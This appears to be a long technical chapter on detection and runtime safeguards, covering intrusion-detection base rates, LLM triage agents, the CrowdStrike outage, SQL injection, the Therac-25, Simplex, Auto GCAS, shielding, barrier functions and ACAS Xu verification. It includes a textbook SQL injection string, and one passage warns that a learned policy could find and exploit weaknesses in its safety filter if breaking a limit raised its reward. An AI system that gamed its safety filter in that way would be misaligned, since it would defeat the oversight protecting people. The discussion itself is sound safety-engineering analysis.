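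Antivirus companies now widely use classifiers trained on huge collections of labelled files. This fits Sommer and Paxson's argument, because these classifiers mostly look for similarity to known malware. The data problem remains for network traffic. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, first reproduced the near-perfect scores common in the field. The best detectors reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of attacks found) of 0.997 on a widely used dataset from 2017, with a random 70% of the data used for training and the rest for testing.

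A single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, so a random split puts some of them in the training data and some in the test data. Campos then kept each attack's connections together and tested the detectors only on attacks they had not been trained on. The best score fell to 0.596. On a version of the dataset with corrected labels, the best score was 0.949, so bad data explained much of the drop. But detectors trained on the 2017 data and tested on a closely related 2018 dataset found at most 68% of attacks.

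One classifier detected cross-site scripting suspiciously well, given that the attack consists of text planted in a web page and the data included none of that text. Campos suspects that it had learned some accident of how the dataset's creators staged the attack. Even the score of 0.949 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.4%, which at Axelsson's base rate would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day and 18 true ones. The score is high despite this because nearly a quarter of the dataset's records are attacks.

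### What a security team sees

Axelsson had to guess the base rate, but Yang, Chen and colleagues measured one in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 provided by the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The center's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 1 in 10,000 related to a successful attack. Even the quietest days brought over 2,600 alerts per person, although from 2020 a router handled some of them automatically by blocking the sender.

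At least 27% of the alerts were for attacks that failed. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, in which the detector correctly matched its pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is correct but useless if the organisation needs that version for an old system. Security analysts interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic in *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. A more accurate pattern would not remove these alarms, because the detector lacks information about the organisation.

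The alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period. Eleven is a small sample, and the team had other tools whose alerts Yang and colleagues could not see. In one attack that did cause alerts, the intruder connected to a badly configured database and downloaded three files to the server two minutes later. Nearly all of the attack's roughly 1,100 alerts came after this, when the compromised server began to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Over twenty years, the team detected 66% of 227 successful attacks on the day they happened, but its investigations took 53 days on average.

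Language models might take over some of the reading. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts and let them search the logs before deciding which to dismiss. Five common agent designs each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, as if an empty search proved that nothing had happened. Asking an agent to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

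Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides, with more evidence required to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and, by a calculation from their figures, wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones (1.2%). If both rates held at the supercomputing centre, 100,000 alerts would shrink to about 1,200, including nearly all of the ten that mattered. That would be a big help to nine people, though more than 99% of the alerts they read would still be false alarms. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because 220 of the test's 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server, and a system that passes these on would also pass on many of the failed attacks.

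### Antivirus on people's own laptops

Laboratory tests of antivirus products use collections of known malware and do not involve users. Polytechnique Montréal ran a study closer to a clinical trial, with 50 people over four months. Microsoft's *Evaluating anti virus products with field studies* describes the study, in which participants bought laptops at a discount and used them as their own. Every laptop had the same antivirus product and extra software that recorded possible infections.

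According to results published in 2013, the antivirus product detected malware on 38% of the laptops and missed unwanted software on 20%. Because the trial had only 50 laptops, the true rate of missed software could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Every participant had the product, so the trial could not measure how many infections it prevented. Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues later reported in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018) that computer expertise, heavy network use and file sharing all correlated with malware attacks. More expert users were at greater risk, perhaps because they installed more software or trusted themselves too much.

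For companies, the best-known yearly figures come from Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. The median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. In 2024, 57% of the victims first heard of the intrusion from someone else, such as the police or the attackers. Detection has surely improved, but ransomware has also shortened the median, because extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid. The figures also exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered.

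### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new detection rules. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals and banks lost access to their systems, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

Part of CrowdStrike's detector runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can observe all programs and is hard for malware to switch off. This also makes it part of the trusted computing base of every computer that uses it. A new detection rule tested a 21st input value, but the detector's code supplied only 20. The detector read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of this kind had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the detector had never read it. CrowdStrike's program for checking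 new rules was also written for 21 values. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file containing the rule by hand.

A bounds check would have helped only if the detector had then skipped the faulty rule and kept running, because a panic inside the kernel would also have stopped the computer.

A programming error caused the outage, but the way signature detection works made it much worse. Attackers constantly change their methods, so CrowdStrike sent new rules to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the detector. CrowdStrike has since begun to release rules in stages, which limits the damage from a bad file but delays protection against new attacks for some customers.

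### Spam, card fraud and broken guarantees

Detection works much better against spam. Nobody can write down a rule that separates spam from wanted e-mail, since one person may welcome an advertisement that another considers spam. But the base rate is favourable, because close to half of all e-mail is spam. With the error rates in Axelsson's example, a filter that reads a million messages, half of them spam, would catch 495,000 of the 500,000 spam messages and wrongly flag 500 of the 500,000 legitimate ones, a precision of 99.9%. Users also constantly correct the filter's mistakes, which provides the labelled data that network security lacks.

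Card fraud is rare, at a few hundredths of one percent of card spending in Europe, so most fraud alarms are false. They can still be worthwhile, because the response is cheap. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the loss that a response prevents and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding pays if

p · L > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a fraudulent payment costs $200 and an unnecessary text message to the cardholder costs $1 in money and annoyance, the bank should send the message whenever the probability of fraud, p, is above 0.5%. A precision of 2% is therefore good enough for the bank, though it is far too low for a security officer who needs an hour for each alarm.

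Detection can also reveal that a guarantee has failed. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it. The digital signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds, so customers' computers accepted it, and up to 18,000 organisations installed it. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation that December, after its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account. The registration broke no rule, but the employee had not made it. By then the infected updates had been circulating for about nine months.

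### SQL injection: a filter or a separate channel

For some attacks, engineers can choose between detecting them and making them impossible. SQL is the language in which most websites query their databases. Suppose a shop looks up a customer's orders by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as a name turns this into

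```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The last condition is true for every row, so the database returns everybody's orders. This is *SQL injection*, which has been publicly known since 1998.

A filter in front of the website can search the input for suspicious text such as `' OR`. It has to recognise every way of writing an attack that the database would accept, without blocking a customer named O'Reilly. In 2022 the security company Claroty got past the filters of five major vendors by writing part of the attack in JSON, a data format that databases had supported for years but the filters could not yet parse.

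The alternative is a *parameterised query*, which sends the code and the data separately:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
run(query, name)
```

The database works out the structure of the query before it looks at the name. Whatever the visitor enters, it can only be a value to compare with the customer column, so the attack above finds the orders of a customer with a very strange name. There is no error rate to measure and nothing to update when attackers find a new spelling. (Language models read instructions and data as a single stream of text, which is why people try to build detectors of prompt injection.)

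The guarantee covers only queries that use placeholders. Placeholders can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, so a page that lets visitors choose which column to sort by needs another safeguard. More often, a programmer joins text in one query out of thousands, or nobody has rewritten the old code, which is the problem of scattered checks again. In 2023 criminals used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Libraries can solve this problem by using types to accept only query text that the programmer wrote as a constant. The compiler then rejects any query text containing a visitor's input. Google has published such a library for the language Go. Filters remain useful for old software that its users cannot change, and they can protect a website for the days or weeks until a fix is available.

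### AI bug-finding and the case against patching

Searching for flaws and repairing them is also a form of detection, aimed at the program instead of the attacker. Anderson's panel called it futile in 1972 because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. AI has made the search much easier and has already found flaws in open-source libraries, Rust's standard library and seL4.

False alarms are a problem here too. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless and apparently written by AI. Fewer than 5% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. A few months earlier, one researcher's AI findings had led to about 50 fixes in the same program, largely because the researcher had checked them carefully. A reported memory error can be easier to confirm than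 an intrusion alarm, which may take days, because the tool that found the error can often produce an input that anyone can use to crash the program.

Whether this overturns Anderson's argument depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one that the defenders leave. The chance of finding at least one of n remaining flaws is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

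If the defenders repair 90% of the flaws, 100 remain and the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. The attacker's success rate falls to 40% if they repair 99%, and to 5% if they repair 99.9%. Patching therefore does little to stop a determined attacker until only a few flaws remain. Earlier defenders could not repair that many flaws in a large program. AI tools may make this possible for programs that change slowly, especially if attackers use similar tools and mostly rediscover flaws that the defenders have already repaired. However, new code keeps adding flaws, and the calculation assumes that everyone installs the repairs.

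A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and an AI system that can find unknown flaws should have little trouble working out an attack from the patch. Easier bug-finding therefore shortens the time users have to update. This is manageable for a browser that updates itself overnight, but much harder for a hospital scanner or factory controller that needs new tests after every change. Some older devices no longer receive updates at all.

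## Interlocks and backup controllers, from Therac-25 to learned controllers

A hospital that cannot patch a machine quickly can still protect patients with an *interlock*, a separate device that stops the machine from running in a dangerous state. The interlock in a microwave oven, for example, cuts the power when someone opens the door. An interlock is a simple form of runtime enforcement, and it works without any information about the cause of the danger.

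When the Canadian company AECL designed the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, it left out several of the usual interlocks and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications.

### The Therac-25

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct the accidents from lawsuits and government records. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. This beam was about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in its path.

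This probably happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit and then corrected it to "e" for electrons.

1. The software had already started to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. The operator made the correction within those eight seconds.
3. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part missed the correction and kept the beam settings for X-rays.
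4. No part of the program compared the two, so the screen showed "beam ready".

The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads and got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. The radiation saturated the detectors, so they read far too low and the screen showed an underdose. The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. Three weeks later the same error killed a second patient at the same clinic.

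The older Therac-20 had this error too. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes tripped its fuses and breakers three times a week. After the accidents in Tyler, the university's physicist traced these failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on when the error occurred, so it had never hurt anyone.

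The circuits protected patients but also hid the fault. Each blown fuse was evidence of a software error, but nobody followed it up. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, where nothing caught the error. Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that nobody can tell whether software is safe by looking at the software alone, because its safety depends on the system around it.

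A different error, this one in a software interlock, caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program was supposed to check the turntable's position whenever a certain variable was not zero. To keep the variable above zero, the set-up routine added 1 to it on every pass. But the variable was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during such a pass.

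Yakima's staff had seen a similar burn a year earlier and had ruled out the machine as the cause. AECL had recently changed the turntable's position switches and told hospitals that this made the system safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". It made the change after an earlier accident, without establishing that a faulty switch had caused it. AECL's first safety analysis had left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. An operator at another clinic had been told in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

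The US regulator eventually required protection that did not depend on the software. AECL added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable's position. A regulator who worked on the case wrote that nobody could be certain they had found every software error, but that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences. Leveson reports that engineers in many industries still replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the remaining ones.

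### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Shutting down is a good fallback for a radiotherapy machine but a bad one for an aircraft. The *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, instead hands control to a simpler controller. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) sought a way for factories and armed forces to install new control software without stopping the system or risking an accident. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pole while audience members rewrote the control software. They could insert any errors they liked, but the control never got worse.

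In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting. Suppose we have a fast program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. We let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. We then check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

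A steering command is harder to check because there is often no quick test for whether it is right. Sha's switch therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the switch lets the command through, even though the command may be a poor one. Otherwise, the switch rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight-control software is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. A backup controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

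The trusted computing base still includes the switch, the simple controller and whatever separates them from the complex controller, but no longer includes the complex controller itself. Errors in the complex controller must not corrupt the simple one or prevent it from running on time. A kernel such as seL4 can provide this separation.

### When to switch

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed v. The simple controller can only brake, with deceleration b, and needs a reaction time t before the brakes take effect. The car travels vt during the reaction time and v²/(2b) while braking, so the switch must act before the distance to the obstacle falls to

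D = vt + v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 m.

The switch has to act slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s and the complex controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car may have moved 2 m closer and reached 20.3 m/s, a speed from which it needs 51.4 m to stop. The switch must therefore act at about 53.4 m.

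### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the complex controller that nobody can verify, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over just before a crash, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

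The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* divides the system into a monitor and a controller that flies the recovery. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, looks up the highest terrain under that path, and adds a buffer. The project's *GCAS Details* bases the buffer's size on possible errors in the measured position, the terrain map and the predicted path, and on the height lost while the computer works.

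A simplified calculation shows roughly how much height a recovery needs. Suppose a jet dives at 200 m/s, 30° below the horizontal, and pulls up with an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times that of gravity. It then follows a circle with a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 m and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 m before it is level. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 100 m. The recovery must then begin at least 234 m plus the buffer above the highest terrain.

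The monitor starts the recovery only when a collision is highly likely. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Waiting until the last moment makes false alarms rare, because hardly any pilot would deliberately come that close to a collision. This limits the size of the buffer, since a larger one would protect against bigger errors but cause more unnecessary recoveries.

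In tests that ended in 2010, the system flew 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014, and AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness from g-forces and survived because the system flew the recovery, according to Edwards AFB. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this type.

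These figures come from the organisations that developed and use the system. But the count of saves is more convincing because the system is not allowed to intervene early. When it did intervene, the pilot had not yet reacted and had very little time left to do so.

### Shielding a learned policy

Neither Simplex nor Auto GCAS depends on how the main controller works, so a learned policy can replace it without a proof about the policy's neural network. *Shielding* applies the same approach to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, and a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

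To find the unsafe actions, engineers build an *abstract model*, a simplified version of the world with a limited number of states, and treat safety as a game between the controller and its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps it in safe states forever, whatever the environment does.

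In this example, a car follows a truck on a road divided into squares. There are d free squares between them, and the car's speed s ranges from 0 to 3 squares per turn. On each turn, the controller lowers s by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the car moves s squares. The truck then stays where it is or moves one square ahead. The car crashes if it has to move more than d squares.

A computer solves the game by starting with all states and removing the bad ones in rounds:

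```
round 1   remove (d=0, s=2), (d=0, s=3) and (d=1, s=3)
          because the car crashes even if it brakes

round 2   remove (d=2, s=3)
          because braking leads to (d=0, s=2) if the truck stays

round 3   nothing left to remove
```

The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a removed state. At d = 3 and s = 2, for example, the car may brake or keep its speed, but it may not accelerate, because this could lead to (d=0, s=3). At d = 3 and s = 3, it may only brake. Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, because the computer removed those that had none. A car that starts in one of these states can therefore always stay safe, provided the model is correct.

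When the policy assigns a probability to each action, the shield sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 1. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) adds a default policy for states in which the shield permits no action. Such states can occur if the shield does not come from a complete solution of the game.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a small grid world where an agent can slip into lava. The software automatically generated the abstract model and calculated the risk of every action in every state. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and another blocked those above 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

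Some accidents were to be expected, because small risks add up over many actions, as they do over repeated attacks on memory tagging. Over 100 independent actions, a 1% risk per action gives a 63% chance of at least one accident, and a 0.1% risk gives about 10%.

A policy trained behind a shield may also have learned little about avoiding the lava by itself. Its good record would then be partly due to the shield, just as the Therac-20's was partly due to its protective circuits. Anyone who moves the policy to a system without the shield could repeat AECL's mistake, so it is worth recording how often the shield intervenes.

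### Control barrier functions

A shield works with separate states and a short list of actions, while the speed of a car or the pitch of an aircraft changes continuously. For such systems, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the system's state x that measures how much safety margin is left. The system is safe as long as h is at least zero. Each command must satisfy the inequality

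dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If it shrinks as fast as the inequality allows, it follows h(0) · e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never becomes negative.

In many machines, the command u affects the motion linearly, so that dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The inequality then becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

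This is linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted command closest to the one that the main controller wants.

For the car, we can take the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance, and ignore the reaction time:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car's acceleration is a, then dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b (αh/v − 1)

With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

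| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A Simplex switch would not override the controller until 40 m, when it would brake as hard as possible. The barrier function starts to slow the car at 80 m. A larger α delays the intervention, so with α = 2 the car could still accelerate at 60 m.

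The required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² while h is positive, because the formula for h accounts for the strength of the brakes. If we had used only the distance as the margin, the car could have a large margin and still be unable to stop. Finding a suitable function is much harder for an aircraft, which has many variables and limited controls.

### Flights on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe is the first use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing experimental control software. Their system, Guardrails, avoids the need for an explicit formula for the margin by simulating a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180°:

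1. From the current state, the computer predicts the aircraft's path if the turn began now.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path, and also checks that the turn ends in a safe state. The lower of these two values is h.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is λ = e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant.

λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the aircraft follows the backup manoeuvre. This works like Simplex, except that the switch is gradual.

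In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits. In one, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. In another, the pilot kept rolling towards a closed area for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft flew along the area's edge.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, although the aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The system limited the commanded load rather than the measured one, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bounced slightly near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

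Learned policies have flown the same aircraft, the X-62A. In 2023, under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, one flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board the X-62A who could take over. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later team that trained a new type of neural network for live flight within six months, whereas training in the DARPA programme could take years. These flights did not involve real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents.

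The Guardrails tests therefore did not include a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation that combines a learned pilot with a safety filter based on barrier functions. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter made it turn away.

The theorem behind Guardrails also applies to learned policies, as long as their commands don't jump abruptly when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A test pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is also a reasonable substitute for a badly behaved policy. But a policy that trains behind the filter for millions of simulated flights could find weaknesses that a test pilot would not find in five flights, especially if breaking a limit increased its reward.

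### What the guarantee depends on

Engineers can use any of these methods without understanding the main controller, but each one requires a model of how the machine moves, accurate measurements of its state and a fallback action that is always available.

If the model is wrong, the system may intervene too late. On a wet road, the car in the braking example might decelerate at only 2.5 m/s² and need 90 m to stop. If the switch triggered 50 m from the obstacle, the car would hit it at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Designers can assume the worst road surface, but then the switch will intervene unnecessarily on dry roads.

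A more accurate model can be too large to solve as a game. Singletary and colleagues describe level-wing flight with three variables and general flight with eight. Dividing each variable into 100 steps gives the smaller model a million states and the larger one 10¹⁶. At a billion states per second, a computer would need almost four months for a single round on the larger model. A coarser grid reduces the work, but the shield must block any action that would be unsafe somewhere in a large cell, including many that are harmless in the aircraft's actual state. Guardrails avoids the grid by simulating only one manoeuvre from the current state, but it may intervene when a different manoeuvre would have left more room.

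Sha and colleagues assumed from the start that the system's state can be observed. The Therac-25's saturated detectors violated this assumption, and even a correctly programmed monitor that relied on their readings would also have found an underdose. The buffer in Auto GCAS covers position and map errors of the expected size, but it would not help with a tall new mast missing from the map. A camera-based system has a bigger problem, because another learned network may have to estimate where the obstacle is. If that network misses a pedestrian, the switch treats the road as empty, even if its braking-distance calculation is correct.

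The fallback action depends on the situation as well as the machine. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery, which can always withhold another dose. A car can usually brake, but stopping on a railway crossing may be worse than driving on. The X-62A's level turn could be dangerous if there is a second aircraft to the side. Two rules can also require opposite fallbacks, such as climbing to avoid a hill and descending to avoid another aircraft. Designers then have to find a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, or keep the main controller out of every situation where none exists.

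## Proving properties of a neural network: aircraft collision avoidance

A backup controller protects an aircraft without any proof about the neural network that flies it. Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself never gives a dangerous command. Researchers have tried this most often on a set of small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft.

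### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises a drone how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers worked out the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. The table is more than 2 GB, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls too large for older aircraft electronics. The designers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 MB.

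*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, which has seven inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. The designers divided the last two into steps and trained one network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

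Between the inputs and outputs are 300 units in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. This last operation is called ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise.

An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for all the situations between the entries. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad output in a situation between those simulated.

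### Why a kernel is easier to prove

If each of the five inputs is a 32-bit number, a network has about 10⁴⁸ possible input combinations. A computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 10³¹ years to try them all. But a large number of states does not by itself rule out a proof. A kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, and the seL4 proof covers every state of a kernel with far more memory than that.

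The seL4 team could prove its invariants one kernel operation at a time, without having to list the kernel's states, because programmers had written each operation as a separate piece with a reason behind it.

A trained network has no such pieces. Training adjusted about 13,000 numbers in each ACAS Xu network until its outputs came close to those in the table, and nobody chose any particular number for a reason. A researcher may discover what a unit usually responds to, but a proof needs a statement that holds for every input, so it has to work from the arithmetic of the whole network.

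Someone also has to state the property mathematically before it can be proved. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so a property such as "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" can be written as a few inequalities. The inputs of a camera-based network are pixels, and nobody has a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian, which is why a network is trained to find them.

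### Bounds and cases in a two-unit network

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how the proofs work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2, and the proof fails even though the property is true. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the ranges don't record that both units depend on the same x.

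Splitting on the sign of x repairs this:

```
if x ≥ 0   then y = x + 0      which is between 0 and 1
if x ≤ 0   then y = 0 + (−x)   which is between 0 and 1
```

The true range is therefore 0 to 1. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, so a computer can easily find its largest value over a region like this.

A network with n units has 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Many patterns are impossible. In the small network, for example, the two units can never both be on. A solver that detects such a contradiction early can discard every pattern that contains it.

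Some networks leave few such shortcuts. For example, we can turn a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and conditions like "a or b or not c" into a network with inputs between 0 and 1. For each variable x, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. For the condition above, it computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. The network then adds up all these terms. The total is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle.

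Proving that this network's output always stays above zero therefore means proving that none of the 2ⁿ possible answers solves the puzzle. For every known algorithm, the worst-case time to solve such puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to the same class of hard problems as these puzzles.

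### How Reluplex searched

Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property.

1. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value before ReLU and one for the value after, and at first it ignores the connection between them. This leaves only linear inequalities, which the long-established simplex algorithm can solve.
2. It compares the solution with the ReLU rule. If we ask for y ≥ 1.5 in the small network, the simplex algorithm might propose x = 0 with unit outputs of 1 and 0.5. Both outputs should be 0, so Reluplex adjusts the values and tries again.
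3. If it has adjusted the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.
4. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property, which completes the proof.

Earlier tools built for this purpose could handle 10 to 20 hidden units. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the 300 units, after which the bounds settled the rest. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the networks:

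| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good score if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all |
| Strong right turn if the intruder is near and coming from the left | 1 | proved |
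| No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The last failed property exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even if the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong in these cases, and nobody noticed until a tool had tested it on every input.

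### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, developers of such tools have competed every year on shared problems. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

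The best tools no longer rely mainly on the simplex algorithm. They enclose each unit between straight lines, which preserves some of the connection that plain ranges lose. In the small network, for x between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

If we add these, x cancels and we get y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds quickly for large networks, and the tools split on units only where the bounds are too loose.

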